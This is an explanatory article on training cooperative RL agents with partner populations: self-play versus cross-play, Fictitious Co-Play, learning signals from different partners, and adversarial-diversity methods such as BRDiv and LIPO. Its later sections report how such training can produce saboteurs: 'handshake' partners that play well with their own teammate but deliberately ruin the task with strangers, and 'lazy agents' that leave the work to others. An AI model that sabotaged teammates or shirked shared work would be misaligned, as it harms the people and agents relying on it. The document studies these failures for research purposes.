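# Rogue and sparse partners in the training populations of cooperative agents

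## How cooperative agents are trained with a population of partners

A cooperative agent is a computer program that chooses actions in a task where it and its teammates succeed or fail together. A teammate may be a person, a robot from another manufacturer or another company's program, and the agent often first meets it when the task begins. Designers cannot train an agent with every teammate it will meet, so they usually train it with a collection of stand-ins called a partner population. How well the agent later works with unfamiliar teammates depends a good deal on what that population contains. Papers call the agent in training the ego agent, the ad hoc teamwork agent or the cooperator. Plainer terms are "student" for this agent and "partner" for any teammate it plays with.

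### Rewards, policies and returns

The simplest shared-reward task has two agents and runs in steps. At each step both agents observe something about the state of the task and choose an action. The two actions together change the state, and both agents receive the same number, the reward. An agent's policy is its rule for acting: given what the agent has seen and done so far, the policy assigns a probability to each available action. The return is the total reward over an episode, which is one play of the task from start to finish, usually with later rewards counted at a discount. For two policies π₁ and π₂ the expected return is

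J(π₁, π₂) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the discount. There is one J for the pair, so neither agent can gain at the other's expense.

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. The agent starts out acting almost at random and plays many episodes. The learning algorithm compares the return that followed an action with the return it had predicted for that situation. It makes the action more likely next time if the return was higher than predicted, and less likely if it was lower. Training requires no examples of good play, but it does require a partner, because J depends on both policies. The easiest partner to obtain is a copy of the agent itself.

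### Why practice with a copy is not enough

Training an agent with a copy of itself is called self-play. It produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker, but it works less well for cooperation. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) shows why with a game of ten levers. Two players each pull one lever without talking, and the pair earns 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise.

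Suppose a developer trains a policy for this game in self-play. At first the two copies pull levers at random and match one time in ten. By luck, they match on lever 4 a little more often than on the others. Pulling lever 4 has earned more than predicted, so training raises its probability. The copies then match on it even more often, and by the end of training both pull lever 4 every time. A second developer runs the same code with a different random seed and ends up with lever 7.

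Three terms describe what happens next:

- The **self-play** return is what a policy earns with itself or with the teammate it trained with. For both developers it is 1, the maximum.
- The **cross-play** return is what the same policy earns with anyone else. Lever 4 with lever 7 earns 0, and over many independent runs the average is 0.1.
- The **best response** to a partner is the policy that earns the highest return with that partner. With the lever-7 player it is to pull lever 7, which earns 1.

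Two sound policies can fail together if they follow different conventions, which are arbitrary choices that work only because both partners make them. Researchers measure this failure by pairing every policy from a set of training runs with itself and with every other, then recording the returns in a grid. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) defines the average self-play score as the mean of the grid's diagonal and the average cross-play score as the mean of the rest. A large gap between the two scores indicates that the policies rely on conventions.

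In larger games, researchers usually cannot compute an exact best response to a partner, so they train a policy with that partner alone and use its return as an estimate of the best possible return. The estimate can be too low. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library and benchmark for this kind of research, reports that students trained with varied partners sometimes score higher with a partner than the policy trained only with that partner.

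The same method works for chess because an opponent's mistakes do no harm there, according to *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019). In a two-player contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program plans for the strongest reply, so a weaker reply can only help it. In the paper's example, the program's plan would earn 3 points against the strongest reply, but it earns 7 when the human errs. When the players share a reward, the program plans for a partner who plays the ideal move, so a mistake can hurt both. In the matching example, the plan would earn 8 points with an ideal partner, but the human does something else and both get 1.

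### Three test games

Most of the experiments use one of three games, each of which punishes poor coordination in its own way.

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, plate it and serve it for a shared reward of 20. A good partner takes the nearest job and steps out of the way in a narrow kitchen, while a bad one blocks the corridor or holds a plate when the pot is empty.

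In **Level-Based Foraging**, agents move about a grid collecting food. Each agent and food item has a level, and a group can load an item only if its members' levels add up to at least the item's level (*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, 2020). A good partner walks to the same high-level item as the student and loads it at the same time, while a bad one waits beside a different item or never loads.

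**Hanabi.** *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed this card game as a test for AI. Players see everyone's cards except their own and try to build five coloured stacks for at most 25 points. Hints are scarce and three wrong plays end the game, so a good partner gives hints that let the student infer more than they literally state. A bad partner plays cards blindly or gives hints with a private meaning. Hu and colleagues found a pair in which one agent named a colour to mean "discard your first card" and the other took the same hint to mean "play your second".

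The gap from the lever game also appears in full-size games. Hu and colleagues trained twelve Hanabi agents with a strong self-play method. The agents averaged 23.97 points with the teammates they had trained with and 2.52 with one another. Overcooked V2, a newer version of Overcooked, lets each cook see only part of the kitchen, changes the recipe after every delivery and deducts points for a wrong dish. In one of its kitchens, self-play agents earn 172 points with themselves and 36 with agents from other training runs, according to figures compiled in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026). In four of the six kitchens, the average with agents from other runs is below zero, which is worse than if both cooks had stood still.

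### Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination

Two research traditions study this problem. The older one, ad hoc teamwork, took its name from a challenge that Peter Stone and co-authors set in 2010, which was to build an agent that can "efficiently and robustly collaborate with previously unknown teammates" on tasks to which all of them can contribute. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists its assumptions. The agent cannot agree on roles or signals with its teammates beforehand. It cannot rewrite their policies, though its actions may influence what they do. All of them share a common objective, but teammates may also have private aims that do not conflict with the task. For example, a footballer with a bonus for goals is still trying to win, but may dribble when a pass looks better.

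*ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) defines a competent partner as one that reaches at least a set return K when paired with its best response. This test is lenient, since a partner passes if some agent could do well with it. The lever-7 player passes easily, even though it does badly with the lever-4 player.

Zero-shot coordination is the newer tradition. Hu and colleagues imagine several designers who build agents separately for the same task. The designers may agree in advance on a general training method, but not on the resulting policies, and the agents then meet once, with no time to learn about each other. Such agents have a reason to avoid arbitrary conventions. Suppose one of the ten levers pays 0.9 instead of 1. The other nine are indistinguishable, so two strangers who each pick one of them match with probability 1/9 and earn about 0.11 on average. If both instead pick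 the 0.9 lever because it is unique, they earn 0.9. Self-play never settles on that lever, because partners trained together can agree on one that pays 1. Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, does settle on it, because it trains the agent with a copy of itself for which the interchangeable levers have been shuffled. The designer must first tell the algorithm which parts of the task are interchangeable, which is easy with levers and card colours but can be hard elsewhere.

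Mirsky and colleagues class zero-shot coordination as a special case of ad hoc teamwork, and many authors use the names interchangeably. Researchers still disagree, though, about what kind of partner to expect. Avoiding conventions makes sense if the partner comes from an equally careful designer, but if the partner could be anybody, the student has to cope with whatever convention it meets. *ConventionPlay* (2026) takes the second view, on the grounds that people do not always settle on the distinctive option even when there is one. For those who share this view, training with a population is the natural method.

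### Build a population, then train the student

The usual recipe has two stages. In the first, the designers collect or generate a set of n partner policies. In the second, they freeze those policies, so that the partners no longer learn, and train the student by reinforcement learning. For each episode they draw one partner at random, every partner having the same chance. The student therefore learns to maximise its average return over the set:

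maximise over π: (1/n) · [J(π, partner₁) + J(π, partner₂) + … + J(π, partnerₙ)].

In the lever game, training with a varied population can teach the student to copy its partner. Consider a version in which the two players pull ten times in a row and see each other's choice after every pull. The population contains ten partners, each of which always pulls a different lever. A student with a memory can guess on the first pull and then copy the partner's choice on the other nine. Its expected return is 0.1 for the guess plus 9 for the rest, or 9.1 out of 10. The self-play policy that always pulls lever 4 averages 1 with the same partners. If the population contained only the lever-4 partner, the student would score 10 by always pulling lever 4 and would have no reason to learn copying.

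This is why the student's policy usually depends on the history of the episode, while its partners' policies often depend only on the current state. But a memory does not guarantee the skill. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) trained sequence models on records of play in Overcooked V2 and then paired them with unfamiliar partners. The models often scored below random baselines and did not improve as the history grew longer.

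### Fictitious Co-Play

The two-stage recipe is modeled on Fictitious Co-Play, which Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They started from the observation that strangers differ in their conventions and their skill. When two people meet in a corridor, for example, the convention can be to step left or to step right, and either works if both people follow it.

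The partner population came from 32 agents trained in self-play that differed only in their random seed, which was meant to cover a range of conventions. To cover a range of skill, the population included three snapshots of each agent: one from before training, one from when it reached half its final reward, and one from the end of training. This gave 96 partners without any extra training. The student then trained with frozen partners drawn uniformly from this population.

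In Overcooked, the student beat agents trained by self-play, agents trained together in a changing population, and agents trained with an imitation of human play. The student and a policy that imitated people made 10.6 deliveries per episode when the student had trained with all three kinds of snapshots, but only 4.7 when it had trained with just the fully trained ones. With partners that acted at random, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0. This comparison removes the untrained and half-trained snapshots together, so it doesn't show which of them helped.

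Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play with the agents online. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered the most soup, and participants preferred it to all the other agents. One possible reason is that in kitchens with two pots, it used both almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot, a convention left over from self-play. The researchers acknowledged that someone has to choose the training population by hand, and that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large one.

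Five years on, the recipe is still widely used, but it now has rivals. *JaxAHT* compared methods with equal computing budgets and careful tuning. No method was best everywhere, and Fictitious Co-Play was among the three strongest overall. Recent work changes parts of the recipe. *PopGen* (2026) samples partners more often if the student does badly with them, and *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies the environment along with the partner.

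Fictitious Co-Play does much worse in Overcooked V2, where agents from separate runs average between 1 and 46 points with each other, depending on the kitchen. Chirra and colleagues got between 137 and 218 from the best coding agent in each kitchen, without a partner population. A coding agent is a large language model that writes the policy as a program, tries it out in self-play and revises it. The result shows that good coordination does not require a population. It is weaker evidence about coordination with difficult partners, because the partners in these tests were other coding agents and, in Hanabi, bots modelled on human play, none of them built to work against the team.

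### Sparse populations and rogue partners

A set of training partners can cause problems if it is sparse or includes rogue partners. In a sparse population, only a few partners are informative for the student at its current skill level, meaning that the student's choices with them affect the return and it still has something to learn. Rogue partners lower the shared return, either by design or as a side effect of their own training. The definition of ad hoc teamwork excludes teammates who work against the task, but a training population may include them, especially when an algorithm generated its members.

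These are practical concerns because agents already work alongside partners their makers did not choose. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of self-driving cars from rival companies on the same road and coding tools in which models from several providers work on the same program. It also describes a game that led to an honest misunderstanding. One player sees a cat or a dog and can switch on a light to tell a teammate which it is. A right guess earns the pair 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and a safe alternative guarantees 5. Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean "cat", and GPT-5.2 read it as "dog".

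A clash of conventions can look much like incompetence or sabotage to the teammate who loses points. The right response differs in each case, and a student can learn to tell the cases apart only from the partners it trains with.

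## When a partner gives the student something to learn

A student can learn from a partner only if the student's actions affect the return and it still tries more than one of them. Both conditions follow from a short calculation for a student that chooses once between two actions.

### The learning signal from one partner

Suppose the student plays with one frozen partner. It chooses action A with probability x and action B with probability 1 − x. With this partner, A earns a return of a on average and B earns b, so the expected return is

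J = x·a + (1 − x)·b.

Most learning algorithms change x indirectly, by adjusting a stored number θ that measures the policy's preference for A. The formula x = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) turns θ into a probability. When θ is 0, the student picks each action half the time. As θ grows, x approaches 1 but never reaches it.

The policy gradient is the rate at which J rises as θ rises, and the algorithm changes θ in proportion to it. Raising θ slightly raises x at the rate x(1 − x), and raising x slightly raises J at the rate a − b. The gradient is the product of these rates:

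dJ/dθ = x(1 − x)(a − b).

This product is the learning signal from the partner. It is zero when a equals b, because the student's choice of action then has no effect on the return. It also shrinks as x approaches 0 or 1, because a student that almost always takes the same action rarely finds out what return the other would bring. The factor x(1 − x) peaks at 0.25 when x is 0.5 and falls to about 0.01 when x is 0.99.

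*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives the formula for any number of actions. The gradient for each action is the action's probability times the gap between its return and the student's average return. In a task with many steps, the gradient also depends on how often the student reaches the situation where it makes the choice. A partner can therefore prevent learning by keeping the student away from that situation. For example, a student that never reaches the stove cannot learn to cook, even if cooking would bring a high return.

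A student can still have much to learn when the signal is weak. Mei and colleagues describe a case with three actions that earn 5, 4 and 4. If the student has nearly stopped experimenting and picks the best action only once in 500 tries, its average return is almost a full point below the best possible, yet the gradient is smaller than 0.003.

### Five partners in one kitchen

Imagine a kitchen with a single order for soup. The return is 1 if the team serves the soup in time and 0 if it does not. At the start, the student either cooks, and then does whatever job comes next, or waits with a plate for someone else's soup. Let x be the probability that it cooks. It might meet any of these partners:

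- The server plates and serves any finished soup but never cooks. The team succeeds if the student cooks, and the pot stays empty if the student waits.
- The mastered partner is the same server at a later date, when the student has learned to cook 99 times out of 100.
- The blocker stands in the only doorway to the stove, so the order fails whatever the student does.
- The coin flipper cooks if the student does not, takes the finished soup and tosses a coin to decide whether to serve it or throw it away.
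- The idler stands in a corner. A student that cooks can also plate and serve the soup alone, but it finishes in time in only 60% of episodes. Waiting never works.

The table describes each partner separately. A trainer can calculate the last column, a common proxy for the learning signal, from the success rate p alone.

| Partner | x | Return if the student cooks | Return if it waits | Success rate p | Learning signal | p(1 − p) |
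|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mastered partner | 0.99 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Blocker | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flipper | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Idler | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

The server's signal shrinks to a twenty-fifth of its original size as the student masters it, while the blocker never gives any signal. Wang and colleagues object to training with partners like the blocker because, if the return is low whatever the student does, the student gets little information about the behaviour that competent partners reward.

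The idler contributes nothing to the soup, and even a perfect student fails with it in four episodes out of ten. But the student's choice still matters a great deal, so the learning signal is more than half as strong as the server's. The idler teaches the student to do the whole job alone, which may or may not be the right habit with a partner who works.

How much a student learns from the idler also depends on the student. Suppose a student has trained only with partners who do the cooking, and now cooks in one episode out of a hundred. Its learning signal from the idler is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.6, or about 0.006. A beginner gets a signal 25 times as large from the same partner, although the experienced student has more to gain from learning to cook. The same population can therefore be sparse for some students but not others.

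The server and the coin flipper produce the same success rate but affect the student very differently. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, changes θ after every episode. A common version subtracts the predicted return, here 0.5, from the actual return and multiplies the difference by 1 − x if the student cooked or by −x if it waited. With the server, cooking succeeds and changes θ by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Waiting fails and changes θ by (−0.5) × (−0.5), which is also 0.25, so every episode makes cooking more likely.

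When the student cooks with the coin flipper, it succeeds half the time, which raises θ by 0.25, and fails half the time, which lowers θ by 0.25. The same happens when it waits. The changes cancel out on average, but they still move the policy at random, so an uninformative partner can add noise as well as waste time.

### When the success rate is a good guide

In a full-size game, trainers cannot easily compare the returns of all the student's possible actions with each partner. They can easily count successes. If the pair succeeds in a share p of episodes, the return is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and its mean is p. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean:

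p·(1 − p)² + (1 − p)·p² = p(1 − p).

If a pair succeeds with probability p, the product p(1 − p) is zero when the pair always fails or always succeeds, and highest at p = 0.5. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, call this product learnability and use it to select training tasks. Their intuition is that p is the chance of a successful episode to learn from, and 1 − p is the most the student could still improve. Other researchers have since applied the idea to partners.

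With the server, the student succeeds exactly when it cooks, so p equals x and the variance equals the learning signal. In general, the variance has two parts:

p(1 − p) = x(1 − x)(a − b)² + [x·a(1 − a) + (1 − x)·b(1 − b)].

The part before the bracket comes from the student's choice and equals the learning signal times a − b. The bracket measures the luck that remains after the student has chosen. It is zero for the server, the whole 0.25 for the coin flipper, and 0.12 of the 0.21 for the idler. The success rate is therefore a good guide only when luck has little effect, so Rutherford and colleagues limit their score to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure.

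If the returns do not vary at all, however, there is no signal. In the two-action case, the signal cannot exceed half the standard deviation of the return. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar limit for language models, with a prompt in place of the partner. If the rewards for a prompt barely vary, the expected gradient for that prompt is close to zero, even if the average reward is poor.

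Three of the seven datasets in the study contained many such prompts, and reinforcement learning did little to improve the model's answers to them. A higher learning rate did not solve the problem, but a short phase of imitation helped. On some datasets, when the model first imitated good answers to 1% of the prompts, reinforcement learning reached 96% of the reward it reached after imitation on all the prompts. A student that makes no progress with a partner may likewise need to see successful play before practice can help.

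Luck is harder to deal with. Tzannetos, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, analysed a REINFORCE student with two actions, one of which succeeds with a fixed probability while the other always fails. They measured progress by how much closer one update brings the student's parameters to the optimal ones, and found that the expected progress is

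2η·p(1 − p/p*),

where η is the learning rate and p* is the best success rate that any policy can reach. The idler fits this description. Its p is 0.3 and its p* is 0.6, so p(1 − p/p*) is 0.15, the same as the learning signal in the table. For the coin flipper, p and p* are both 0.5 and the expression is zero, as it should be. If p* is 1, it reduces to p(1 − p).

Trainers rarely know p*, however. Tzannetos and colleagues set it to 1 for every task in their experiments, which worked well, but they warned that this could lead to poor choices if the best success rates are all below 0.5. Suppose even the best response to a partner succeeds only 40% of the time. When the student succeeds 20% of the time, p(1 − p) is 0.16, and it rises to 0.24 when the student reaches 40% and has nothing left to learn from that partner.

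A student can also learn the wrong thing when the outcome depends on chance it cannot observe. In a task from *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022), an agent crosses up to eight rooms and then eats either an apple or a banana. Only one is correct, and the agent cannot see which, so its best strategy is to pick the fruit that is correct more often. But selecting training levels for their difficulty changes how often each fruit is correct, and the agent may learn from frequencies that do not hold outside training. The paper's remedy is to keep each fruit correct at its true frequency and make only the rooms harder.

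A small sample can hide a real signal. If a student succeeds with a partner in 5% of episodes, there is a 60% chance that ten episodes will contain no successes, in which case the partner will look just like the blocker. The same problem arises when language models are trained on questions with right and wrong answers. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) explains that common algorithms compare each attempt at a question with the average for that question, so a question on which every attempt fails does not change the model. The paper adds that there is little research on how differences among scores above zero affect training.

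The variance of returns captures only part of the gradient, which is one reason to be cautious about those differences. An update also depends on how strongly the parameters influence the probability of the chosen action, as *Manifold Bandits* (2026) points out for language models. In the two-action case, this influence is just the factor 1 − x or −x. In a large neural network, two partners with equally variable returns can produce updates of very different sizes.

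### Teammates of different skill in Overcooked

Bhati, Gottipati and colleagues (2023), in *Curriculum Learning for Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the best teammate for a beginner in a full game. They first trained two Overcooked agents together for 10,000 episodes of 500 steps. Each agent learned to estimate the return of every available action and treated the other agent as part of the environment. The researchers saved copies of one agent after 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 episodes and labeled them low-, medium- and high-skilled based on training time alone.

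They then froze the copies and trained a student from scratch with each one, using five random seeds. The student learned from the team's total reward. The researchers also recorded how much of that reward came from dishes the student itself delivered, and treated this individual reward as a measure of its learning.

Of the three frozen teammates, the low-skilled one led to the highest team reward, followed by the medium-skilled one and then the highly skilled one, although the medium-skilled pairing had caught up with the low-skilled pairing near the end of training. The student's individual reward stayed close to zero with the low-skilled teammate and was highest with the medium-skilled one. All three frozen teammates led to a higher team reward than a teammate that was learning at the same time, possibly because a frozen teammate's behavior doesn't change while the student learns.

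Bhati and colleagues concluded that the low-skilled teammate was the best for the team's reward and the worst for the student's learning, because it had turned the student into a "lazy agent". The term comes from *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017), in which Sunehag, Lever and colleagues encountered the problem when training teams on a single joint reward. The two-action formula gives a possible explanation. If a teammate delivers dishes whatever the student does, a and b are almost equal, as they are with the blocker, but both are high. The team therefore does well, but the student has almost nothing to learn from.

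The individual reward is a doubtful measure of laziness, though, because it counts only deliveries. A student that loaded every onion while its teammate did all the serving would also score zero. The student may have learned something. Its teammate was frozen, so if the team's reward rose during training, the student's behaviour must have changed, even if it only stopped getting in the way.

*Asynchronous Training of Mixed-Role Human Actors in a Partially-Observable Environment* (2024), a study of human players, had a similar problem. Its game recorded only a joint score for a waiter and a chef, so it was hard to tell who had contributed more or whether an individual had learned. However, the study later tested its human waiters with a chef whose strategy was new to them. Bhati and colleagues did not test their students with new partners, so their results cover performance during training,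 not the ability to cooperate with strangers.

The skill labels are also questionable. The low-skilled teammate led from the start of training, when the student was still acting mostly at random, so it was apparently better at working with a useless partner than the highly skilled copy, which had five times as much training. The highly skilled copy may have come to depend on the conventions of the teammate it trained with, as self-play agents do. The researchers also noticed that the two original agents differed from seed to seed in which one delivered more dishes, so the copies may have differed in their usual role as well as their skill.

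In a second experiment, students changed teammates after each third of their training. One group had teammates of rising skill and another had teammates of falling skill. The team's reward was higher at first with rising skill, but falling skill overtook it after two thirds of the training. The student's individual reward was higher early on with falling skill, but this gain disappeared in the last third. Bhati and colleagues judged falling skill the better order for both the team and the student, but a medium-skilled teammate throughout was better still.

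This comparison does not isolate the effect of the order. The students whose partners decreased in skill took the lead just when the low-skilled teammate arrived, and teams with that teammate also earned the highest reward in the first experiment. A fair test would pair both groups of students with the same partners at the end. The study used one kitchen, one learning algorithm and three copies of a single agent, so it cannot support a general rule about skill. It does give good reason not to use the team's reward as a measure of what the student is learning.

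Later work suggests that the best level of partner skill depends on the kitchen and on the student's progress. In *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025) built partners by mixing the student's current policy with random actions in different proportions, then measured how much the returns varied over ten episodes with each partner. The partners with the most variable returns played much like the student in kitchens that demand tight coordination, but more randomly in kitchens that allow more flexible teamwork. Some of that difference may be due to chance, since a partner's random actions make returns vary even when the student's choices don't matter.

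Ruhdorfer and colleagues also argue that competent partners help a student learn the task early on, and that more random partners are useful later for testing coordination. The same order did better in the 2023 study, but Ruhdorfer and colleagues give this argument as a reason for their design and did not compare the two orders directly. Unlike the 2023 study, theirs tested the students with unfamiliar partners, including some that stood still.

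Lazy agents remain a problem in teams of language models, according to *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025). Researchers now try to measure each agent's contribution by estimating how much its messages change what the others do next. A similar check on the Overcooked student would be to replace it with an agent that stands still and see how much the team's reward falls.

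## Weak, incompatible and sabotaging partners

When a student and its partner earn almost no reward, the low return doesn't show whether the partner is unskilled, follows a different convention or is working against the team. The student can learn far more from some of these partners than from others.

### Five partners with low returns

The ten-pull lever game, in which the players see each other's choice after every pull, makes the differences easy to calculate. Consider five partners:

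- The random partner pulls any lever, with equal chances, every time.
- The limited partner pulls lever 7 five times and then stops playing.
- The incompatible partner always pulls lever 7.
- The constant saboteur starts with a random lever. After that, it picks at random among the nine levers that the other player did not pull last.
- The handshake saboteur starts with lever 7. If the other player does the same, it stays on lever 7 to the end. Otherwise it acts like the constant saboteur from then on.

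The table gives the average return, out of 10, that three policies earn with each partner.

| Partner | Always pulls lever 4 | Guesses once, then copies | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Limited | 0 | 4.1 | 5 |
| Incompatible | 0 | 9.1 | 10 |
| Constant saboteur | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Handshake saboteur | 0 | 1.8 | 10 |

The lever-4 policy does badly with all five partners, and it does best with the random one, from which an agent can learn nothing. The last column shows whether any agent can work with a given partner. But the incompatible partner and the handshake saboteur have the same score in that column, and they differ only in the copying student's returns.

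*Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (Rahman, Fosong and colleagues, 2022) uses much the same test of competence as ROTATE. Some saboteurs pass such tests, including the handshake saboteur, which passes because its own teammate earns a full score.

A student learns nothing from a random partner in the lever game, but in a kitchen it may learn to work alone, as it did with the idler. With a constant saboteur, the student may learn to work around the sabotage, for example by keeping the plates out of the saboteur's reach, unless the saboteur can stop the task altogether, as the blocker does.

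Practice with a limited partner can teach the student to do what the partner can't, which practice with experts may not. Rahman and colleagues tested this in a game where two cooks chop a tomato, blend a carrot, put both on a plate and serve it. Twelve of their hand-written test partners could do only part of this. Students trained with competent, mutually incompatible partners did worse with the test partners than students trained by rival methods.

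A student learns a convention from an incompatible partner, and a varied set of such partners can teach it to copy. Learning from a handshake saboteur is much harder. In *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, Rahman, Cui and Stone (2024) point out that the student finds the high return only if, while exploring, it happens to perform the same actions as the saboteur's own teammate. Picking the right lever out of ten by chance is easy, but if the handshake takes five particular moves in a game with six actions, a student acting at random succeeds in one episode out of 7,776.

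Learning one handshake doesn't help with the next, either. If the population contains ten handshake saboteurs, each with a different opening lever, the student has to make its first pull before it knows which one it has met, so it can satisfy only one of them. The best possible student averages 1.9 points with this population, compared with 9.1 points with ten incompatible partners that don't sabotage.

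### A partner that blocks the corridor

Suppose two cooks, a student and its partner, meet in a corridor just wide enough for both. The partner always walks on the window side, and the student, coming the other way, has learned to do the same. They stop face to face and no soup gets made. The record of the episode looks the same as if the partner had blocked the corridor on purpose.

One way to tell whether a partner is weak, incompatible or sabotaging is to watch it with the teammate it trained with. If the two pass each other and serve soup, the partner is competent and is not a constant saboteur. The next test is to have the student move to the wall side. A partner acting in good faith walks past, while a saboteur either moves across to block the way again or stops working.

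Some partners fail the second test without being saboteurs. A policy trained in self-play may never have encountered a standoff, because its copy always stepped the right way. Not having learned how to respond, it may stand still even after the student has made room. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) similarly reports that people who played Overcooked with a self-play agent complained that it often blocked them, although its training had never rewarded it for lowering anyone's return.

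A partner's behaviour alone may not show whether its blocking is sabotage or weakness, so it helps to know how the partner was trained. If its training rewarded low returns with unfamiliar partners, the blocking is probably sabotage. Otherwise, the partner is competent with its own teammate but weak in unfamiliar situations. For the student, this distinction matters less than whether the student's next move can still change the outcome.

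### Rewarding partners for failing with others

Some saboteurs come from attempts to make training populations more varied. An obvious way to do this is to reward partners for acting differently from one another, but different actions don't always require different responses. For example, two cooks may take different routes around a counter and still do the same jobs. Rahman and colleagues call such differences superficial because the same best response works with both cooks.

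Their method, BRDiv (best-response diversity), compares returns instead of actions. It trains each partner with a designated teammate and estimates each partner's return with every teammate. A population gets a high diversity score if partners do well with their own teammates and badly with the other partners' teammates. In two of three test games, this score correlated strongly with how well students later did with unfamiliar partners (0.77 and 0.80). More recently, Jing and colleagues used BRDiv to generate ten partners, giving self-play a weight of 2 and each cross-play return a weight of 0.5.

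Methods that reward high self-play and low cross-play are known as adversarial diversity. Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023), in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, proposed a particularly simple one called LIPO. It trains a policy A to

maximise J(A, A) − λ·J(A, B),

where B is the other policy in the population with which A does best, and λ sets the weight of cross-play.

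Penalizing cross-play return can help policies discover new conventions. Sarkar and colleagues tested this in a game where two players each choose left or right three times without seeing each other's choices. The pair earns one reward if the first player starts with left and the second player ends with left, which random players do a quarter of the time. Another reward requires one exact sequence of all six choices, which random players produce once in 64 games on average. When the researchers rewarded two policies for acting differently, both almost always learned to earn the easy reward. When they subtracted the cross-play return instead, the second policy reliably found the hard one. The players could not use handshakes because they could not see each other's choices, so the low cross-play return must have come from a real difference in convention.

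Charakorn and colleagues also prove that incompatible policies cannot be similar. If two policies acted almost identically, swapping one for the other would hardly change the return, so a large drop in return means that they behave differently. But this is also true of saboteurs, since a policy that stops working when it meets an unfamiliar partner behaves differently from one that keeps working.

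### How training produces a handshake

Suppose an Overcooked policy earns 200 points with itself, and a designer trains a second policy with λ = 0.5. The second policy might end up in one of three ways:

- It plays just like the first policy and earns 200 in both self-play and cross-play. Its score is 200 − 0.5 × 200 = 100.
- It finds a new way to divide the work, earning 180 in self-play and 60 in cross-play. Its score is 180 − 0.5 × 60 = 150.
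- It plays like the first policy but adds an opening signal that costs 5 points, and stops cooking if its partner doesn't answer. It earns 195 in self-play and 0 in cross-play, so its score is 195.

The third solution wins, although it contains no new way of cooking. In a possible version described by Sarkar and colleagues, one cook puts a plate in an odd place, and its own teammate picks it up. An unfamiliar partner keeps fetching onions instead, and when the first cook sees the plate still there, it sabotages the rest of the game.

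No designer has to program this. Training can arrive at it in small steps:

1. The new policy plays some episodes with a copy of itself and others with the older policy. Rewards count as usual with the copy and are subtracted with the older policy.
2. The older policy does some small thing differently, so certain situations arise only in cross-play. An untouched plate on the counter is one example.
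3. In those situations, bad play improves the score and costs nothing in self-play, because self-play never gets there. Training therefore makes bad play more likely.
4. An opening move that separates the two kinds of episode sooner now allows the sabotage to begin sooner. Training reinforces the move, along with the copy's answer to it.

In a game where the players see each other's actions, the sabotage can begin at the second step.

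Charakorn and colleagues acknowledged the incentive on a poster about an earlier version of LIPO, writing that its agents might not suit people because they would not adapt to the user. But they expected a student trained with such agents to learn to go along with whatever its partner was doing. The lever game suggests that this depends on how the partner reacts to a failed opening, since copying works if the partner keeps to its convention but not if it switches to sabotage.

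Putting too much weight on lowering the cross-play return can also produce weak partners. An appendix to *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* reports that LIPO needed a small weight in three of four games. With larger weights, it produced policies that did badly even with their own teammates, because training favored lowering the cross-play return over doing the task.

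### Counting sabotage in Hanabi

A low cross-play score doesn't prove sabotage, as the lever-4 and lever-7 players show. In *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023) therefore looked for moves that no sensible convention would include. They counted a sabotage whenever a policy played a card known to be unplayable from the information already revealed. The team loses one of its three lives with each such play, and scores 0 if it loses them all.

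The researchers started with four existing Hanabi policies. Rank Bot favours hints about a card's number, Color Bot favours hints about its colour, and Clone Bot imitates human games. The fourth came from off-belief learning, a training method designed to prevent arbitrary conventions. For each existing policy, they trained three new ones with a simpler version of LIPO. Each new policy played three quarters of its games with itself and one quarter with the existing policy, where the rewards were reversed.

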